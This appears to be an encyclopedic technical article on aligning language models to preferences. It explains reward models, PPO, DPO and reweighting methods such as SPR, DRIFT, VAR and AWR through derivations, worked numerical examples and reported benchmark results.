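# Iterative policy reweighting and gradient-based methods for aligning language models to preferences

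## Background: preference training and the reweighting update

Preference alignment trains a language model to favour the responses that people, or AI judges standing in for them, choose when comparing answers to the same prompt. It usually follows pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The best-known methods, such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) and DPO (direct preference optimization), are gradient-based. An optimiser changes the model's parameters in small steps to improve an objective that measures how well the model fits the preferences.

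Iterative policy reweighting multiplies the model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the response's score, which gives a better distribution over responses. The model then learns to imitate that distribution or generates from it directly. One cycle of sampling, scoring and updating is called a round, and the next round starts from the resulting model. In their basic form, reweighting and gradient-based methods aim at the same distribution but reach it in different ways.

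A language model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x, called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The reference policy π_ref is the model that training starts from, usually one that has already had supervised fine-tuning, and a penalty discourages the trained policy from moving far from it.

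### From comparisons to a reward

Preference training uses a dataset of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt x, a response y_w that the judge preferred and a response y_l that the judge rejected. For InstructGPT, the family of models that OpenAI presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking yielded every possible pair, so nine responses gave 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, so datasets of this kind contain a lot of noise and genuine disagreement.

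The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects such pairs to numbers. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r(x,y), and that the chance of a response winning depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response that is one unit ahead wins 73 per cent of comparisons, and one that is two units ahead wins 88 per cent. A reward model is a network that developers fit to the pairs under this assumption. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, and its training minimises

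L_RM = −E[ log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ) ]

where E stands for the average over the dataset. Only differences between rewards enter the formula. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to one prompt therefore changes nothing, a fact that DPO depends on.

Given a reward, the standard objective for the policy is

J(π) = E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with y drawn from π and the whole expression averaged over prompts. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another: here it is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the responses that π generates, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The coefficient β, also called the temperature, sets the price of moving away.

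The penalty is there because a reward model is only reliable on text similar to its training data. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers split their preference data in half, fitted one reward model to each half and trained policies against the first. The two models' scores agreed early in training but diverged at high reward, where the first model scored the policy too highly. This is over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls behind it and eventually drops.

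### PPO

Generating text involves sampling discrete tokens, so the expected reward cannot be differentiated directly. Policy gradient methods instead use samples to estimate which parameter changes would increase it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017) introduced PPO for simulated robots and video games, and developers later applied it to language models.

In each iteration of training, the current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each finished response. Besides the policy, the reference policy and the reward model, training uses a fourth network, the value function, which predicts from an unfinished response the reward that the finished one will get. The training code compares the actual outcome with these predictions to compute an advantage A_t for each token, which is positive if the response turned out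 better than expected after that token and negative if it turned out worse. Before computing the advantages, the code applies the KL penalty by subtracting β times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference policy from the reward at every token.

The policy then takes several passes of gradient steps on the same batch. Let s_t be the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and let ρ_t = π_θ(y_t|s_t) / π_old(y_t|s_t) be the ratio between a token's probability under the parameters θ being trained and its probability when the batch was generated. The loss is

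L_PPO(θ) = −E[ min( ρ_t · A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1−ε, 1+ε) · A_t ) ]

The clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, typically with ε = 0.2. Suppose the policy gave a token a probability of 0.10 when it generated the batch. If the advantage is positive, gradient steps raise the probability until it reaches 0.12, after which further increases do not improve the loss. If the advantage is negative, they lower it until it reaches 0.08. The minimum in the formula makes the clipping one-sided, so if the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the gradient remains and can correct it.

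Clipping greatly improved scores in the original tests. Schulman and colleagues compared variants on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. The average was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. These tests used small networks to control joints and didn't measure the effect on language models, but they show why practitioners worry about the size of each step in this family of methods.

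PPO compares the current policy with two others, which are easily confused. The policy π_old in the ratio is a recent snapshot that the training loop replaces at every iteration. Wang and colleagues stress that the reference policy in the KL penalty stays frozen throughout training. Reweighting methods often use a single policy for both roles.

PPO requires a lot of memory and computation, partly because it uses four networks. It keeps the policy, reference policy, reward model and value function in memory, and trains the policy and value function. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that PPO needs about 40 bytes per parameter, or 280 GB for a model with seven billion parameters, and that DPO needs half as much. GRPO, a later variant of PPO, drops the value function. It instead samples a group of responses to each prompt and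 compares each response's score with the scores of the group.

### The optimum in closed form

PPO approaches the best policy through many small steps. For this particular objective it is also possible to write the best policy down. The derivation is short, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, goes through it line by line. For a single prompt, both terms of the objective are averages over responses from π, so they combine into one:

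J(π) = E[ r(x,y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β · E[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) ) ) ]

This is almost a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator. The obstacle is that the denominator does not sum to 1 over all responses, so it is not a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum repairs that. Call the sum Z(x), and the repaired distribution π*:

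Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore π*, given by the reweighting update, which multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(reward/β) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

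The last equation also shows that maximising the penalised reward, as PPO does, is the same problem as bringing π as close as possible to π*. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) states this equivalence explicitly. PPO and the reweighting update would therefore end at the same policy if both succeeded perfectly.

Take a prompt with only three possible responses, A, B and C, and set β = 1.

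| Response | Reward | Starting probability | Factor exp(r/β) | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 2.72 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 7.39 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

Multiplying each starting probability by its factor gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. These sum to 2.79, which is Z, and dividing each by Z gives the probabilities after one round. The average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35. The objective, which penalizes KL divergence, rises from 0.70 to 1.03. A policy that always answered C would get the full reward of 2 but score only 0.39 on the objective, because it would be too far from the starting distribution. The update shifts probability towards better responses only until the gain in reward from moving further no longer outweighs the added KL penalty.

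The sum Z(x) is quick to compute for three responses, but for a language model it runs over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens, so no computer can calculate the sum term by term.

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference policy, so it can be estimated by sampling, but the estimate is often poor. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that the exponential lets rare high rewards dominate the average. For example, if one response in 10,000 has a reward of 10, all others have 0, and β = 1, the true value of Z is about 3.2. About 99% of samples of 100 responses will not contain the rare one and will give an estimate of 1. Nearly all the rest will contain it once and give an estimate of about 221.

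Some transformations of the reward can make the sum tractable, and *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* uses this approach. For example, if a response's score is the share of the reference policy's responses that it beats, the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt (ties aside), and Z is β · (exp(1/β) − 1). The drawback is that the policy then optimises rank, which does not measure how much better an excellent response is than a good one.

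### DPO

DPO avoids the sum in another way. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the formula for π* and solved it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The troublesome term β · log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. In the Bradley-Terry model only the difference between two rewards counts, so the term cancels. What remains is the probability of a human choice written entirely in terms of policies, and the policy can be fitted to the pairs just as a reward model would be:

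L_DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( β · log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy with a classification loss. For each pair, the policy and a frozen reference policy assign probabilities to both responses. Dividing the policy's probability by the reference's gives a ratio for each response, and the loss falls as the preferred response's ratio increases relative to the rejected response's. DPO needs no separate reward model or value function, and it does not generate text during training. Rafailov and colleagues found that it matched or beat PPO in their own tests on models of up to six billion parameters.

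DPO starts from the closed-form optimum but never computes the reweighted distribution, and instead takes gradient steps on the pairs. Each step raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, scaled by how badly the policy currently misorders the pair, so a pair it already ranks correctly by a wide margin contributes almost nothing. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this scaling could make the model degenerate.

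The loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so training can lower the probability of both, as Lambert notes, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability moves to other responses, possibly ones that are not in the dataset and that no judge has compared. This cannot happen in the same way under an exact reweighting update, because the reward of every response determines its new probability.

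### Repeating the update

A single update starts from π_ref and ends at π*. The iterative version puts the policy of the current round, π_t, in the place of the reference policy:

π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) · exp( r_t(x,y)/β ) / Z_t(x)

Each round solves the penalised objective exactly, with distance measured from the previous policy rather than the original one. For an idealised policy with a separate parameter for every response, this update is the same as one step of natural policy gradient, a gradient method that corrects for how strongly each parameter changes the output distribution.

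The reweighting factors multiply across rounds, so after T rounds the probability of a response is proportional to its starting probability times exp( (r_0 + r_1 + … + r_{T−1}) / β ). If the reward r never changes, the sum is T times r, so T rounds at β give the same result as one round at β/T. In the example, the second round gives 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, the same as a single round at β = 0.5. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the same identity to change the strength of the penalty after training. Dividing β by a number λ raises the reweighting factor to the power λ.

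With a fixed reward and exact arithmetic, extra rounds have the same effect as lowering β. They can also move the policy too far. After two rounds, the policy earns an average reward of 1.76 but scores 0.85 on the original objective at β = 1, down from 1.03 after one round. Further rounds would drive almost all the probability to C. A penalty that looks strict within each round can therefore permit a large total movement, and an experiment that compares three rounds with one at the same β changes both the number of rounds and the effective β. Liu and colleagues illustrate a large movement with a seven-billion-parameter chat model asked how to make a fake credit card. At the trained strength the model advised against it, but at λ = 10, the equivalent of ten rounds, the warning began to lose coherence.

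Multiple rounds are worthwhile when something is refreshed between them, such as the scores. Developers can collect new comparisons on the current policy's output and refit the reward model. The InstructGPT pipeline allowed this, though OpenAI took most of its comparisons from the supervised models. Developers can also define the score relative to the current policy, so that it changes whenever the policy does.

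Iteration may help because later rounds draw better samples. If a policy produces an excellent kind of response 1 per cent of the time, 16 draws will include at least one in about 15 per cent of cases. Once earlier rounds have raised its share to 5 per cent, the figure is 56 per cent, so later rounds have far more good responses to train on. Coverage, the probability that the starting policy gives to the responses a better policy would choose, limits this benefit. The exact update multiplies probabilities, so a response that starts at zero stays at zero.

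The third thing to refresh is an estimate, such as a value function's prediction or a network's imperfect copy of the last round's target.

### Imitation and reweighting during generation

The update defines a distribution, but it does not hand over a model that generates from it. One way to get such a model is to train a network to imitate the reweighted distribution. Ordinary supervised training makes the sampled responses more likely, and here each response counts in proportion to its weight:

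L(θ) = −E[ w(x,y) · log π_θ(y|x) ], with y drawn from π_t and w(x,y) = exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z_t(x)

This weighted fine-tuning still uses gradient descent, but the loss is now a supervised loss on existing text, with weights that stay constant while the network trains and no clipped ratios. In the unified notation of Wang and colleagues, nearly every post-training method multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by some coefficient. PPO and DPO use both positive and negative coefficients, and explicitly lower the probability of bad responses. The weights w are always positive, so a bad response becomes less likely only because others gain more.

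Practical methods cannot compute Z_t(x), so they commonly draw K responses to each prompt and scale the responses' weights to sum to 1 within that group. These normalised weights have sampling error. Four draws from the three-response example might give A twice, B once and C once. The weights are then 0.17 for the two copies of A together, 0.22 for B and 0.61 for C, while the true values are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

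A network may also be unable to match the target exactly, in which case the result depends on how closeness is measured. Weighted fine-tuning minimises KL(π* ‖ π_θ), which penalises the network for giving low probability to responses the target covers, so the network tends to spread its probability widely. The original objective corresponds to the opposite direction, KL(π_θ ‖ π*), which favours concentrating on the target's main peaks. Ji and colleagues argue that DPO also amounts to minimising the first divergence, and they prefer the second for alignment. Their method, EXO, draws K responses from the supervised model, normalises both the target and the policy over that group, and trains the network by gradient descent to minimise the second divergence between them.

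The other way to carry out the update is to freeze the network's weights and reweight the token probabilities during generation. The normalising sum is then easy to compute, because it runs over a vocabulary of some tens of thousands of tokens instead of all possible responses. The reweighting factor is harder to compute, because a reward model is built to score finished responses and choosing the next token requires a score for an unfinished one. The exact factor for a token is the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference policy might complete the response from there. A value function has to be trained to predict this average.

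Liu and colleagues do without one by taking the factor from a second model, a version of the reference model that has already gone through alignment training. The factor is the ratio of the aligned model's token probabilities to the reference model's, raised to the power λ. In practice, they mix the raw scores that the two networks assign to each token, with weight λ on the aligned model and 1−λ on the reference. The method is an approximation, because normalising at each token does not give the same distribution as normalising once over whole responses. Running two models also doubles the memory and time needed for generation. The aligned model itself came from conventional training, so the technique adjusts the strength of an alignment that gradient steps have already produced.

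"Reweighting" has another meaning in this literature. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes weighted preference optimization (WPO), which weights training pairs. Preference datasets often contain responses from other models, some of which the policy being trained would almost never write, and standard DPO weights all pairs equally. WPO multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the probability of its two responses under the current policy, adjusted for length and for the policy's general confidence, so that pairs resembling the policy's own output count for more.

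That weight does not depend on the response's score, and the method does not compute an improved distribution for the policy to imitate. WPO is DPO with different weights on the training data, and it updates the policy only by gradient descent on the weighted DPO loss. The weighting can help. When Zhou and colleagues trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3-Instruct on pairs of responses from other models, its win rate against GPT-4-turbo, adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers, was 33.8 per cent with WPO and 28.2 per cent with DPO.

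## Successive Policy Re-weighting: supervised training on weighted samples

Successive Policy Re-weighting (SPR) aims to train a language model against a reward using only as much memory as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues introduced it in the NeurIPS workshop paper *LLM Alignment Through Successive Policy Re-weighting (SPR)* (2024). They object to the resources needed for RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the standard pipeline that ends in PPO and holds four models in memory at once. SPR loads only one model at each update step.

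SPR improves the policy with a supervised learning subroutine that reweights the policy according to how well its actions performed. For a language model, an action is the text it generates. Training uses both offline data, which exists beforehand, and online data, which the model generates during training. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues argue that the offline data speeds up online training and improves sample efficiency, meaning the model needs fewer new samples to reach a given quality.

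They also claim that SPR significantly outperforms benchmark algorithms. Their conference abstract gives no figures and does not identify the models they trained or the algorithms they compared, so the claim does not show how SPR compares with PPO or DPO. More detailed evidence exists for methods that share its mechanism. The same group later applied reweighting to a frozen model in *Aligning Frozen LLMs by Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025).

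### From the target distribution to a weighted loss

The mechanism behind this family of methods follows from the reweighting update in a few lines. The derivation is general, and SPR's own weights may differ from it. The target π* for a round is the current policy π_t multiplied by exp(r/β) and renormalised. The network being trained, π_θ, should end up close to π*, and weighted fine-tuning measures closeness by the divergence

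KL(π* ‖ π_θ) = Σ_y π*(y|x) · log π*(y|x) − Σ_y π*(y|x) · log π_θ(y|x)

Only the second sum depends on the parameters θ, so minimising the divergence means maximising the average log-probability that the network gives to responses drawn from π*. This would be ordinary supervised training if we had responses from π*, but the only ones available come from π_t.

Importance sampling solves this problem by rewriting an average over one distribution as a weighted average over another. Each sample's weight is its probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second. Here that ratio is π*(y|x) / π_t(y|x), and π_t cancels, leaving exp(r/β) / Z_t(x), which is the weight w in the weighted fine-tuning loss given earlier.

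Because of the cancellation, the weight depends only on rewards, not on the probability any model gave the response. The starting policy affects the loss only through the samples it produced. The training code does not need a frozen reference model or an explicit KL penalty. For a response with weight 2, it computes the supervised fine-tuning gradient and doubles it.

The divergence that PPO minimises, KL(π_θ ‖ π*), is instead an average over responses from the network being trained. In *DRIFT*, Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that PPO has to keep generating text because every update changes the distribution of those responses. They prove that both divergences have the same minimum if the network can represent π* exactly. If it cannot, they show that the two still nearly agree close to the target. However, this proof covers only policies whose distance from the target is less than about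 half the probability of the target's rarest response. That limit is extremely small for responses of a hundred tokens, so the guarantee has little practical use for long texts.

### A round, step by step

In its basic form, a round has five steps:

1. The current policy π_t generates K responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model, or a program that checks answers, gives each response a score.
3. A script computes exp(r/β) for each response and divides it by the average over the K responses to the same prompt. It stores the prompt, the response and the resulting weight.
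4. A copy of the policy trains on the stored file with the weighted loss.
5. The trained copy replaces π_t, and the next round starts from it.

The stored weights for each prompt average 1, so every prompt has the same total influence on training. If all K responses to a prompt receive the same score, each gets a weight of 1, however low the score is. A prompt that the model always fails then has as much influence as one that it always passes. The exact update would leave the policy unchanged in this case, because the target equals the current policy when no response is better than another. With only a few samples, though, training makes the sampled failures more likely. Developers can avoid this by dropping prompts whose responses all score the same.

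### Why scoring and training can happen at different times

The samples and their rewards don't change while the network trains, so weights computed from them before training stay correct through the last gradient step. Only one model therefore needs to be in memory at a time: the policy for generation, the reward model for scoring, and the policy again for training. Peak memory is set by the most demanding stage instead of the sum of all three. Training needs the most because it also stores gradients and the optimiser's running averages, as in supervised fine-tuning.

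DPO needs 20 bytes of memory per parameter, according to the rough survey estimates quoted earlier, and its frozen reference model takes up two of them at 16-bit precision. Weighted fine-tuning doesn't need that model, so it uses about 18 bytes per parameter. For a model with seven billion parameters, that is about 126 GB, compared with 280 GB for PPO.

PPO's stages are harder to separate. Its advantages describe the policy that generated the batch and go out of date as the policy changes, so training has to generate new samples after a few passes. A developer could swap models in and out of memory between stages, but would have to do it at every iteration rather than once per round.

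*MetroRL* (2025) reduces the memory RLHF needs without changing the training algorithm. It trains on a response piece by piece and reuses calculations from generation. In tests on Qwen-3 models, it cut peak training memory by a factor of 3.8 to 5.9. The saving comes from processing long responses differently, not from loading fewer models, but it still weakens the case for switching algorithms just to save memory.

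Separating the stages can also save time, especially when generation is slow. Mu and colleagues trained models to correct their answers over several turns, which requires generating a whole exchange for each sample. They compared their method with UFO, a reinforcement learning method that generates new exchanges throughout training. As the number of turns grew, UFO became much slower, while their method slowed only slightly, even with generation time included.

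### How few samples carry the weight

The main weakness of weighted fine-tuning is that exponential weights can make most of the samples irrelevant. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

ESS = ( Σ w_i )² / Σ w_i²

It equals K if all K weights are equal, and 1 if one sample has all the weight. Suppose a policy generates eight responses to a prompt, with rewards 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3.

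| Reward | Number of responses | Share of weight per response, β = 1 | Share of weight per response, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 3 | 6.0% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 16.4% | 10.2% |
| 3 | 1 | 44.6% | 75.2% |
| Effective sample size | | 3.8 | 1.7 |

At β = 0.5, one response has three quarters of the weight. The network learns what made that response good, but also its accidental features, including any error the reward model missed. Each of the other seven responses takes as much compute to generate and score, but together they supply only a quarter of the training signal.

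When β is small, drawing more samples increases the effective sample size only slowly. If the rewards for a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the effective share of a large sample is exp(−s²/β²). At β = s this is 37 per cent, so an effective size of 8 requires about 22 responses. At β = s/2 it is 1.8 per cent, and the same effective size requires about 440. A small sample can make this share look larger than it is, because the measured effective size is never below 1.

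Mu and colleagues derive a related bound on the number of samples needed to estimate Z to a fixed precision. It grows roughly as exp(2R/β), where R is the highest possible reward. With R = 1, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies the bound by about 500 million. The bound greatly overstates what training needs, because it describes a worst case and holds the absolute error fixed even though Z itself grows. Even so, smaller β was not always better in their experiments, where performance was best at β = 0.1. Larger values produced smaller gains, and smaller values concentrated the weights too much and made training less stable.

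A β of 0.1 would be extreme with the rewards in the table, but Mu and colleagues score answers mainly as right or wrong. If three of eight responses are correct and have the same reward, the effective sample size approaches 3 rather than 1 as β shrinks. Ties therefore keep the weight from concentrating on a single response. Reward models with finely graded scores rarely produce ties, so β must be chosen more carefully.

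### Predecessors in robot control

Robotics researchers worked on this update and its weakness long before anyone applied it to language models. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) wanted robots to learn while operating, but many learning algorithms require trying out random policies, which is not feasible on a physical machine. They reduced the problem to reward-weighted regression, in which the robot tries actions and a supervised step then fits a new policy to them, giving more weight to actions that earned higher rewards. They also rescaled the rewards adaptively to speed up learning. They report that the algorithm learns "smoothly without dangerous jumps in solution space".

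If an action is a response and a situation is a prompt, this is weighted fine-tuning, except that the form used in later work doesn't divide the weight by a separate Z for each situation. The weight is exp(return/β), where the return is the total reward that follows an action. Situations where every action earns a high return therefore dominate. Suppose an easy prompt has two responses with rewards 4 and 5, and a hard prompt has two with rewards 0 and 1. At β = 1, the easy prompt gets 98 per cent of the total weight, even though the gap between the better and worse response is the same for both prompts.

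Relative entropy policy search (REPS), which Peters and others introduced in 2010, maximises the expected return under a strict limit on how far the new policy may move from the old one, measured by KL divergence. The solution has the same exponential form, but the user sets the permitted distance instead of β, and an auxiliary optimisation finds the β that satisfies this limit.

For the eight responses in the table, the reweighted distribution has a KL divergence from equal weights of 0.45 at β = 1 and 1.20 at β = 0.5. Limiting the divergence to 0.45 would therefore give β = 1. If a new reward model doubled every score, the same limit would give β = 2 and leave the weights unchanged. Keeping β at 1 would instead reduce the effective sample size from 3.8 to 1.7.

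*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (MPO; Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) adapted this approach to deep neural networks. It alternates between two steps. The first multiplies the probability of each sampled action by exp(Q/η), where Q is a network's prediction of the total reward after the action and η has the role of β. The second trains the policy on the reweighted actions by supervised learning. Both steps have a KL limit, and the limit on the second keeps the network from overfitting a few heavily weighted samples.

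Predicting Q also lets the algorithm compare several actions in the same situation without the robot carrying them out. REPS lacked this ability, and Abdolmaleki and colleagues consider it crucial for reducing noise. They report that MPO often solved simulated control tasks about ten times faster than the best existing methods.

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, could not reproduce MPO's results and found no public code that did. They proposed a simpler method, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), with two supervised steps per round. One fits a value function V to the observed returns, and the other fits the policy with weights

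w = exp( (return − V) / β )

Subtracting V largely corrects the imbalance between easy and hard situations. In the two-prompt example, with V equal to each prompt's average reward, both prompts get weights of 0.61 and 1.65. If the loss already divided by an exact Z for each prompt, the subtraction would cancel out. Language model methods that normalise weights within each prompt's group of responses therefore get much of the benefit without training a value function.

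AWR deals with the concentration of weight in two further ways. It caps the weights, which stops single samples from causing huge gradients but also flattens the target. It also keeps old data, adding about 2,000 samples each round to a store of the latest 50,000. Because the store includes samples from earlier policies, the target becomes an improvement on a mixture of past policies instead of the current one. Peng and colleagues found that larger stores made training more stable but could slow it down.

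In their experiments on a simulated four-legged robot, the average return was 181 for reward-weighted regression, 1,161 for PPO and 5,067 for AWR. Removing either the value function or the old data clearly hurt AWR's performance. AWR still learned more slowly than the best methods that reuse old data. On the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, it reached 4,996, compared with 8,048 for soft actor-critic, one of those methods.

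AWR's lead over PPO was much smaller when PPO was highly tuned. On a task where a simulated humanoid had to copy a cartwheel, AWR scored 0.78 and PPO 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, while reward-weighted regression scored 0.03. Part of the large gap on the other tasks may therefore come from PPO's settings.

Peng and colleagues also trained AWR purely on fixed datasets. It matched or beat the policies that had produced the datasets, while PPO did poorly. This is encouraging for SPR's use of offline data. However, without a further correction, weighting responses from another source trains the network towards an improved version of that source, not of its own current policy. The exact correction multiplies each weight by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, which can make the weights even more uneven.

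### Results with language models

Mu and colleagues' method, also called DRIFT, applies weighted fine-tuning to language models that answer a question, are told only that the answer is wrong, and try again. The starting model generates several such exchanges for each problem, with up to five attempts in each. Correct answers receive a higher reward if they come early, and repeated answers receive a penalty. The model then trains on only the final attempt of each exchange. The derivation would apply the weight to every attempt, but the earlier attempts in a successful exchange are all wrong. On a mathematics benchmark, training on the final attempt alone gave higher accuracy.

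Mu and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems and measured the share of questions they solved within five attempts, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on five-turn exchanges | 54.9% | 50.0% |
| UFO | 60.2% | 56.1% |
| DRIFT | 60.5% | 55.6% |

DRIFT's lead of 5.6 points over supervised fine-tuning on both models suggests that the weights help, although training only on final attempts probably accounts for some of the lead. The differences from UFO are too small to rank the two methods. PPO scored 51.2 and 51.6 per cent, but Mu and colleagues trained it on single answers and tested it on repeated attempts, so this is not a fair comparison of the algorithms. The setting also suits reweighting unusually well, because a checker can identify correct answers exactly. Mu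 and colleagues leave human preferences and open-ended dialogue to future work.

DRIFT normally runs for a single round, so it can reinforce only behaviours the starting model already produces. Mu and colleagues also tried generating new exchanges with a partly trained model and continuing training from there, which brought a modest further gain.

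## VAR and DAR: weights from a fixed dataset and from fresh samples

Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR) and Direct Advantage Regression (DAR) both train a language model by weighted fine-tuning. VAR weights the responses in an existing dataset and fits the model to them in a single training run. DAR generates new responses from the current policy every round and weights those instead.

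### VAR: fitting the optimum from existing responses

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, derive VAR from variational inference, a statistical technique for approximating a distribution that is too hard to compute. The technique searches a family of manageable distributions for the closest match. Here the hard distribution is π*, the closed-form optimum of the penalised reward objective, and the family consists of all the policies the network can represent. Du and colleagues measure closeness by KL(π* ‖ π_θ), which leads to the weighted loss derived earlier, with the reference policy as the source of samples:

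L_VAR(θ) = −E[ ( exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x) ) · log π_θ(y|x) ], with y drawn from π_ref

Gradient descent trains only π_θ. The reference policy and the reward model stay frozen, so the target never moves.

The derivation assumes that the responses come from π_ref, but existing datasets often contain other models' responses. In one experiment, Du and colleagues used UltraFeedback, in which several language models answered each prompt. Training on such data improves on the source of the responses rather than on π_ref, as with AWR's fixed datasets.

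For that experiment they also kept only the best-scored of the four responses to each prompt, so they had already chosen between good and bad answers when they selected the data. With one response per prompt, a weight only determines how much that prompt counts and cannot favour one answer over another.

### How VAR estimates the normalising term

Z(x) is an average over all responses to a prompt, and a dataset may hold only one or two of them. VAR therefore borrows responses from other prompts in the same training batch. For prompt x_i in a batch of B examples, it computes

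Ẑ(x_i) = (1/B) · Σ_j exp( r(x_i,y_j)/β ) · π_ref(y_j|x_i)

The sum runs over all B responses in the batch, including answers to unrelated questions. A batch of eight examples therefore needs 64 reward scores, which Du and colleagues compute and store before training.

This formula is hard to justify. If the responses came from π_ref, the average of exp(r/β) alone would estimate Z, and multiplying by π_ref would count the same probability twice. Du and colleagues instead assume that the responses in a large batch are spread uniformly over all possible texts, which would make the multiplication correct up to a constant. But eight fluent answers to eight questions are far from uniformly spread.

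The formula can also cancel the reward. Suppose the reference model gives a prompt's own response a probability of 10^−40 and each of the other responses, which answer different questions, 10^−60. Unless one of the others has a vastly higher reward, the prompt's own response makes up almost all of the sum in the weight's denominator. Its factor exp(r/β) is then in both the numerator and the denominator, so a good answer and a bad answer get almost the same weight. Using average probabilities per token would narrow the gap, but the prompt's own response could still dominate because an answer to the wrong question also tends to earn a low reward.

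Du and colleagues tested the estimate by changing the batch size. The average score on four benchmarks was 67.49 with a batch of two, 68.28 with four and 68.42 with eight. Drawing eight separate responses to each prompt from the reference policy gave 68.32. They conclude that the batch estimate, which takes less compute, is good enough. But the same pattern would appear if the weights hardly mattered. A comparison with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same responses would separate the two explanations, but their score tables don't include one.

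### The dispute over negative weights

VAR's weights are exponentials, so they are always positive. Du and colleagues regard this as an advantage over DPO and other methods that explicitly lower the probability of bad responses. They consider the general loss −w · log π_θ(y|x). If w = −1, the loss equals log π_θ(y|x), which falls by 2.3 each time the probability drops by a factor of ten. This loss has no minimum, so gradient descent can keep lowering it by making one bad response less and less likely, whatever this does to the rest of the model. With positive weights, the loss cannot go below zero.

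The bound is correct, but Du and colleagues also state that the loss reaches zero when the policy puts all its probability on the highest-weighted response. That is true only if each prompt has a single response. In the three-response example from the background section, the target probabilities after one round were 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The loss is lowest, at about 1.0, when the policy matches those probabilities, and it is infinite when the policy always gives the best response.

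The argument also does not carry over directly to DPO, because DPO does not use a fixed negative weight. Its loss, −log σ(margin), is never below zero, and the weight on the rejected response shrinks toward zero as the margin grows. At β = 0.1, when the log-ratio of the preferred response exceeds that of the rejected one by 50, the weight is about one seventy-fifth of its starting value. A weakness remains, because the loss keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. PPO instead limits the damage by clipping, which removes the gradient once a token's probability has dropped by a fifth.

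Without negative weights, training on few samples can make a bad response more likely. Suppose a policy gives a harmful response with probability 0.001. The response appears in a group of four with a reward of 0, while the other three have rewards of 2. At β = 1, the exact update would cut its probability to about 0.00014. But in the sampled loss, the harmful response has 4 per cent of the group's weight, far more than its current probability of 0.1 per cent, so training on this group makes it more likely. The error averages out over thousands of groups, because most of them do not contain the harmful response, and training on those groups makes other responses more likely and the harmful one less likely. A small dataset has too few groups for the error to average out.

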